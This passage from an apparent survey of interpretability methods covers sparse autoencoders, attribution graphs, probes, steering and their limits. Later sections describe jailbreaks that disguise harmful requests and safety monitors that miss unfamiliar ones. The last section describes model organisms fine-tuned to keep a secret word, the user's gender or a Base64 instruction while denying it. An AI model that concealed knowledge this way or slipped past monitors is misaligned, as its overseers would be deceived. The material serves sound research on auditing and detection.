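| 2 units of A | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2 units of A, 1 of B | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |

The first reconstruction is perfect. In the second row, the overlap between A and B cancels B's signal, so the SAE misses B and underestimates A. The reconstruction is missing a quarter of the activation's squared length. Features overlap less in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but a real SAE also has to distinguish tens of thousands of features.

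Training a dictionary doesn't label its features. To test labels, McDougall and colleagues show a language model some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to describe the feature. They then give the language model that description and a shuffled list of texts, and it has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Features that are active less often score slightly better.

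A high score shows that the description predicts when a feature is active, at least on texts like those in the test, but it doesn't show what the feature does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic researchers misinterpreted features even in addition, where they could check every input. From text examples, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9.

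### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features approximate the MLP's computation. A crosscoder learns one set of features for activations from several layers or models, so it doesn't have to relearn the same concept at each layer.

Ameisen and colleagues combine the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

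### Concepts nobody chose in advance

A dictionary can show a concept that nobody thought to look for, because it needs neither a named property nor a matched pair of prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the rhyming couplet with a line that ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in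 about half of the poems they examined.

Researchers could also have confirmed this with activation patching, but only if they already suspected that the line break mattered. The dictionary suggested both where to look and which word to look for.

Features are also finer units than heads and layers. An MLP's output mixes everything the layer computes, whereas Ameisen and colleagues typically found about a hundred active features per token, out of millions. For addition, they found separate features for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Neurons offer a similar level of detail without a training run, as Arora and colleagues showed with their circuits.

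### From Dallas to Austin

The clearest example of a graph built from such features is the question about Dallas that Arora and colleagues later traced with neurons. Asked for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first works out "Texas" or has simply memorised the answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and proceeded as follows:

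1. Replace the outputs of the model's MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions. This gives the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and normalisation scales, and hold them fixed in the replacement model.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the final logits.
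5. Delete the features and connections with little influence on the answer, and group features with related meanings.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. With attention and normalisation fixed, the connection between two features is linear, and its strength is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes from it to the later one. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of the connections that lead to it. With invented numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive the following:

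| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" features | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" features, directly | 0.4 |
| Error terms | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.5 |

The error terms supply 17% of the input here. The graph cannot explain that part because error terms have no incoming edges and no labels.

In the real graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to use both.

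The error terms make the replacement model's output on this prompt equal the original's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that were not capitals.

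Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

These tests are good evidence for a "Texas" step. The researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to pick groups that happened to work. The changed answers are stronger evidence than the changed features, because the intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between features. But the tests cover whole groups and a few prompts, and most of the graph's individual connections remain untested.

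### What the graph leaves out

Without the error terms, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, since Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

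Errors also accumulate along a path. If each step loses 20%, 64% remains after two steps. In one example graph, features and input tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced through them back to the prompt. Graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer tend to have longer paths. On the same prompt, features and tokens in such a graph still accounted for 78% of the input to the important nodes, but the share of influence traced back to the prompt fell to 37%.

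Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attended to a particular token, because they hold attention fixed. RelP has the same limitation. For example, when a sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and then repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Path patching is better for finding that out.

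Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published examples come from that quarter. For someone who needs an explanation of one particular answer, the method is more likely to fail than succeed.

### Counting the cost

An SAE with 65,536 features on a residual stream of width 4,096 has two matrices of 65,536 × 4,096 numbers, or about 537 million weights. A full set of tuned lenses for a 32-layer model of the same width is the same size. One such SAE for each of the 32 layers would bring the total to about 17 billion weights, roughly twice as many as in an 8-billion-parameter model, with 2.1 million features to label.

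A cross-layer transcoder is larger because each feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. With 65,536 features per layer and 32 layers, it would have about 150 billion weights.

The published training costs vary just as widely:

| Dictionary | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| One SAE, 73,728 features, Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens | About 12 hours on one A100 GPU |
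| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features, Gemma 2 2B, 1 billion tokens | About 210 H100 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features, Gemma 2 9B, 3 billion tokens | About 3,844 H100 hours |
| The whole Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 | About 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the first figure, and Ameisen and colleagues estimated the two for transcoders. At an assumed price of $3 per H100 hour, the transcoders would cost about $630 and $11,500. Most research groups can therefore afford to train a single SAE, though a first attempt may need several runs to find good settings.

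Google DeepMind (2024) also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations for Gemma Scope. A smaller project can avoid most of this storage by computing activations during training and keeping only a buffer of them. A buffer of ten million vectors of width 4,096 takes up 82 GB at two bytes per number.

Gemma Scope 2 is more ambitious, with 40 dictionaries for each layer. Twelve are SAEs, which cover three places in the layer at two sizes and two levels of sparsity. Another eight are transcoders in the same sizes and sparsities, with and without an extra linear connection. Each of these 20 has a second version for the chat model. Multi-layer dictionaries add to the compute required because their number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues saved training time by starting these from finished single-layer dictionaries.

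### Which models have dictionaries

Researchers who can choose which model to study will find pretrained dictionaries for many of Google's Gemma models. Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Type | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs (attention output, MLP output, residual stream) | All five | Every layer |
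| Transcoders | All five | Every layer |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers together |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | All layers together |

The original collection for Gemma 2 also remains available, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* page. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card explains how to load its dictionaries with SAELens, a software library that also lists a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a library that generates feature graphs for several popular open-weight models, and the website Neuronpedia displays the graphs.

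SAE coverage is less even outside Gemma. Researchers have trained SAEs on Pythia, SmolLM and Llama 3 8B, but often only on the few layers a study covered, so a model that "has an SAE" may have one dictionary at one layer. Before planning a project around an SAE, a researcher should check which model version, layer and place within the layer it was trained on. In Gemma Scope 2, for instance, the attention SAEs take as input the heads' outputs before a matrix combines them, so feeding them the vector after that matrix gives meaningless features.

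### Using a base model's dictionary after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model seldom has its own dictionary, but its base model may. Reusing the base model's dictionary has shown promise for chat models. McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the base model's SAE, then continued training it on conversations in which Gemma had written the replies. They cite earlier DeepMind work in which SAEs trained on base models usually kept their reconstruction quality and the meaning of their features when applied to chat models.

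The first check for another fine-tuned model is to run the base model's SAE on both the base and fine-tuned models with the same texts and compare the unexplained variance. If it is much higher on the fine-tuned model, the SAE needs further training on that model's activations, which should take less compute than training a new one.

The base dictionary could miss a behaviour that fine-tuning added while barely raising the SAE's average error. Suppose the SAE normally leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, and fine-tuning adds a direction that is active on one token in a thousand. Even if the unexplained share on those tokens jumps to 60%, the average rises only to about 15.05%. Listing the tokens where the error rose most is a better way to look for such a behaviour than checking the average.

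### The part that stays unexplained

In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a JumpReLU SAE with about 160 active features per token explained 85% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left an error of 21.7%.

The missing part can contain what a researcher is looking for. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refuses, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so researchers can't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. A dictionary is likely to do worst on unusual inputs, because its training data contained few of them.

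Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but tend to split concepts into narrower ones. Across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. To compensate, the researchers grouped related features by hand.

The features a dictionary has found can still pass a causal test despite its reconstruction error. But because of that error, the lack of a feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

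### Different seeds, different features

Training an SAE twice on the same data can give different features, which should not happen if its dictionary lists the model's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% of their 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

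Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

The result depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported in 2024 that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier high-overlap results came from smaller dictionaries and an older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on activation size. They also found more overlap with that design than with TopK. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

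Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend trained dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features also span the same low-dimensional spaces across seeds, even though their individual directions differ.

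For example, suppose one SAE covers a plane with the three directions from the earlier example, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so the two SAEs share no features even though they describe the same plane.

If a feature appears with only some random seeds, there is therefore less reason to think it is one of the model's own units, though its label can still be accurate. Before relying on a single feature, a researcher can check whether it also appears in an SAE trained with a different seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with extra seeds for this purpose, at selected layers and in one combination of size and sparsity. All the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope used the same seed, so similar features in neighbouring layers may partly reflect the shared starting weights.

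### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", which adds $2\lambda$ to the training loss. If the direction for "lion" also includes the direction for "starts with L", the "lion" feature can represent both, and this term falls to $\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" feature that stays inactive on "lion", an effect called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same effect with a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

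Absorption mainly makes the label less reliable. Texts that strongly activate the first feature all contain words starting with L, so the natural description looks right, but it omits the L words that don't activate the feature. The direction may still be a good one, and adding it to the residual stream may still have the expected effect. Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector and takes its inactivity to mean that the property is absent. To catch these exceptions, the test set should include examples that fit the label, whether or not they activate the feature. A test set built from the feature's activations will miss many of them.

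### High scores without learned features

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well language models can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activations.

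At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one.

A random transformer still receives real text made of distinct tokens, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and the description of that feature will be correct. To measure how simple such features are, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as features became less tied to single words, but stayed low in random models.

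This undermines the metric, but it doesn't show that features from a trained model are meaningless. The entropy results suggest that they differ from the features of a randomly initialized model. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title is closer to what the experiment supports.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version has fixed random feature directions, and another has a fixed random encoder. A third can adjust its feature directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The editing test below changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about that subject stay the same.

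| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's claim that random baselines match trained SAEs rests mostly on the third version, which also reached 0.88 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. But this version isn't very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training turn a direction by up to 37°, so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. That is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly random versions do clearly worse on both measures in the table.

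The result for detecting a concept with a single feature is harder to dismiss. An SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, where chance was 0.50. Among 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some by accident. A feature should therefore count as detecting a concept only if it beats the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size.

The same paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The best, TopK, recovered 43%.

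The recovery rate was low partly because most features were rare. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all activations, and the SAEs found almost no others. An SAE can therefore describe much of what a model usually represents and still miss most of its concepts. The rarest features were active about once in 316,000 samples, and a fine-tuned behaviour with an unusual trigger could be just as rare.

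## Detecting and steering a concept you can already name

A concept too rare for an SAE to learn may still be easy to find if you can name it and collect examples. For instance, a researcher might want to know whether a model represents harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for help with hurting someone. About a hundred prompts are often enough to fit a direction in the residual stream for detecting the concept or steering the model.

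### Fitting a direction

1. Collect examples with and without the concept, matched as closely as possible in length, topic, punctuation and format. Hold some back for validation, and build a separate test set from a different source.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the residual stream at several layers. The last token is the usual position for a property of the whole prompt. Another option is to score every token and keep the highest score.
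3. Fit a direction at each layer.
4. Choose the layer and position on the validation examples, then measure accuracy once on the test set from the different source.
5. Add the direction on prompts without the concept, remove it on prompts with the concept, and record what the model does.

A difference-in-means vector subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^{-}$$

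The dot product $v \cdot h$ then scores a new activation. A linear probe instead learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$, so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 on examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others.

The two methods can give different directions. In the invented activations below, the first coordinate is the text's formality plus the strength of the concept, which is either 2 or 0, and the second coordinate is formality alone.

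| Formality | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−1, −3) | (−3, −3) |
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |

The averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so $v = (2, 0)$. The examples with the concept score −2, 4 and 10, and those without it score −6, 0 and 6. A threshold of 2, halfway between the average scores, gets only four of the six right because formality also affects the first coordinate. A probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which subtract the formality. It then scores every example with the concept at 2 and every other example at 0.

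The difference in means is better for steering. Adding it to (0, 0) gives (2, 0), which has the concept at full strength and the same formality. Adding the probe's weights gives (1, −1), which also has the concept at full strength but makes the text less formal. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point about SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. The encoder's directions are fitted to detect features and may not represent them cleanly, so the decoder's directions are the natural choice for steering.

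Steering computes $h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$, where the strength $\alpha$ needs tuning. One way to remove a concept is to subtract $v$, which changes (5, 3) to (3, 3), the activation for equally formal text without the concept. Another is to set the coordinate along $v$ to its average for concept-free text, which gives (0, 3) but also erases the effect of formality on that coordinate. The second method is still useful when the concept's strength varies, because subtracting a fixed vector would then remove too much or too little.

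### Detection with clean examples

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAE features on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples that included it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as examples without it. The data cost less than $0.00006 per example, or under a cent per concept. The test set also contained harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

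The detection measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The steering scores in the last column run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
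| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing an SAE feature with the same 144 examples closed about 90% of the gap between the labelled feature and the difference in means. So the dictionary usually contained a suitable feature, and the main problem for detection was bad labels. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, did almost as well. Many of these concepts have a recognisable vocabulary, so the benchmark is less informative about concepts without one, such as deception.

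### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

An ordinary probe trained on enough clean examples hardly needs a dictionary. SAE features might help more when examples are scarce or mislabelled, because a probe on a few meaningful features is less likely to fit noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

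Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score and measures it on test data. They did this with five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added. If the SAE probes contributed something new, the average test score should have risen. With plentiful data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

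They then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. Validation scores are unreliable when data is mislabelled, so for that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average, even when up to half the labels were random.

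SAE probes also often did worse across eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. Removing features that looked irrelevant helped on two of three tasks, but by much less than the SAE probes had lost.

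Some early results had favoured SAEs. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest activation across a prompt instead of its activation on the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they could also combine information from several tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe a repeated pattern of promising SAE results disappearing after a serious search for a strong baseline.

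One partial exception was a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. Logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, whereas the SAE was trained without labels. But the feature and logistic regression had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

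### Harmful requests in disguise

In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the same idea on a task with more practical importance. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, additions meant to make a model comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained.

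The shifted test set used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks from the training set. For example, the model had to repeat a text in capital letters instead of counting its words. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850. Layer 20 of 42 worked best, as it did for ordinary probes in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. Taking the highest score over all tokens worked slightly better than reading only the marker at the end of the user's turn.

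A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature fit even the training data as well. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, to see whether the SAE had lost relevant information. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUROC fell by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The information the SAE lost therefore mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts. This loss is especially harmful in a safety monitor, which has to catch new jailbreaks.

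Smith and colleagues point out that the linear probe may combine many smaller signals, in which case even a perfect dictionary might need many features for the task. The experiment therefore does not show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE missed. The researchers concluded from this and similar results that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

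### Changing what the model writes

Early steering experiments gave some reason for optimism about SAEs. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda started with a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write angrily, computed by subtracting the activation for "Calm" from the activation for "Anger". They used an SAE to decompose the "Anger" activation into features, and adding only the strongest of these worked better than adding the full vector. For a wedding vector, a hand-picked set of sensible features did much worse than the original vector, but removing two irrelevant features for spaces from the original improved it.

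In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (November 2024) made one of the first systematic comparisons of the logit lens, tuned lens, probes and SAEs. They used these methods to insert ten topics, such as coffee and yoga, into text from four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To steer with a lens, they raised the chosen token's score, then converted the edited scores back into an activation with a pseudoinverse.

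Prompting worked best, followed by the lenses, which inserted the topic about 50–60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. The probes needed larger edits and still steered poorly, even though they had classified every training and test sentence correctly. The test favoured the lenses, though, because it counted a success when the topic word appeared, and a lens edit pushes directly towards that word. On three broader concepts, religion, gendered language and French, no method was reliable across models. The logit lens could not be used for French because no small set of tokens represents the language.

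AxBench's steering test is closer to ordinary use of a chat model. The researcher adds a concept's direction while the model answers general instructions, and a language model rates how well the reply includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the final score 0, as when a reply includes the word "baseball" but is otherwise useless.

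By this measure, the difference in means scored 0.239 and the labelled SAE features scored 0.165, but the difference in means scored higher in only 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Linear probes scored 0.098 even though they are excellent detectors. The formality example may help explain why. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept did not improve steering.

Layer choice mattered much more for steering than for detection. In the 9B model, the difference in means scored 0.322 for steering at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31, while its detection scores at those layers were 0.955 and 0.921. A layer that works well for detection therefore still needs to be tested separately for steering.

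Prompting scored 0.894, far above all the simple directions. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect the concept and to make replies containing it more likely, reached 0.543. Prompting is therefore the sensible choice for someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball. Steering is useful for testing whether a particular direction affects the output.

### Better ways to choose features

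The poor result for SAEs prompted several replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little useful effect on the output. One such feature activated on the word "primary", and amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Arad and colleagues therefore select features with an output score, which measures a feature's effect on the model's predictions. Computing the score takes one forward pass and requires no examples of the concept.

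*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) proposes another way to select features, based on how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. On three models, selecting features this way improved steering more than selecting them by output score. These results support the distinction between detecting a concept and producing it, which also appears in AxBench's results for probes.

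Jørgensen and Hansen report that steering with SAE features can work about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They labelled the features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few in other posts. They kept at most the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength separately for each. The features matched the LoRA score on several sites, though prompting remained better.

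This is good evidence that poor labels had hidden some useful features, but weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning. AxBench tested a sample of features under their published labels, accurate or not, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which had measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels account for most of the improvement.

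More recently, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best ones for steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe worked about as well, so the paper suggests including them. This method and Jørgensen and Hansen's both require labelled examples, which are already enough to compute a difference in means. The replies make an existing dictionary more useful for steering, but none gives a strong reason to train one for a concept researchers can already name.

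### Concepts that come out of the analysis

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept most of the negative results but think they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, but other tasks require discovering it, for example when an auditor wants to know which unexpected properties of a text bias a model's decisions. Researchers cannot collect labelled examples of a concept that nobody has thought of.

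In an early version of the DeepMind experiment's data, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent result partly depended on using the SAE to find the problem. They doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone.

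Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE feature for punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an SAE by running their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The probe gives only one combined direction to inspect, whereas an SAE can separate several patterns. It is therefore plausible that SAEs help discover unexpected patterns in data, but they should still have to outperform the probe search, which takes less compute.

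When a model has no SAE, a researcher can still use another model's SAE to examine the data. Smith and colleagues suggest running the dataset through a model with published SAEs, such as Gemma 2, to look for accidental differences between the classes. The researcher can then fix the examples and train a probe on the model of interest.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

An accurate probe may be tracking a correlate of the concept, as the question-mark problem shows. To test this, the researcher needs examples that separate the two, in this case harmful questions, harmful instructions, harmless questions and harmless instructions. If the probe's score follows the question mark instead of the intent, the probe has learned the wrong property. Testing on new examples in which question marks and harmful intent are still correlated would not reveal this.

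The model may also represent the concept without using it for the behaviour under study. In the DeepMind experiment, a jailbroken request kept the label "harmful" even if the model complied. The probe's almost perfect score suggests that information about harmful intent was still present in many cases where the model did not refuse. A monitor can use this information even if the model does not, but explaining why the model refuses requires causal evidence.

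Patching along the probe's direction or the difference in means would provide this evidence. The experimenter starts with two prompts that the model treats differently, such as a request for help opening the lock on one's own shed and the same request about a neighbour's shed. The experimenter then runs the second prompt, replaces only its activation's coordinate along the direction with the value from the first, and measures whether a refusal becomes less likely. The same patch along random directions of equal length gives a baseline, and patching the whole activation shows how large an effect patching at that layer can have.

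If the refusal becomes less likely and the random directions have little effect, the model's decision depends on something along the direction. Adding the direction to harmless prompts is weaker evidence, because a large enough push can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. If the patch does nothing, the model may ignore the information, or later layers may have restored it from elsewhere. Repeating the patch at all later layers, with a direction fitted at each one, helps distinguish these two cases.

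A successful patch could still work by changing a correlate of harmful intent that the model uses. Researchers can check this with a second pair of prompts that have the same intent and differ only in the suspected correlate, such as whether the request is phrased as a question or an instruction. If patching the same coordinate between these prompts also changes the refusal rate, the direction carries more than harmful intent.

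## Finding what a fine-tuned model hides

Someone who suspects that a fine-tuned model hides something cannot fit a probe, because they don't know what to look for. Researchers study this situation by training a secret into a model, which they call a model organism, and checking whether an investigator who doesn't know the secret can find it.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned chat models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

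- A "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word, which doesn't appear in its training data either.
- A second model answers personal questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.
- A third receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing it.

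They built the first two on Gemma 2 9B and the third on Llama 3.3 70B, choosing models that already had published SAEs. The comparison therefore excludes the compute needed to train a dictionary, and the SAEs may lack features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given one prompt, the reply, and the output of one interpretability tool. It got one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

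The logit lens tool gave the auditor the most probable tokens at a middle layer. For the SAE, Cywiński and colleagues first had to choose among the active features, since some are active on almost any text. They scored each feature $f$ as

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

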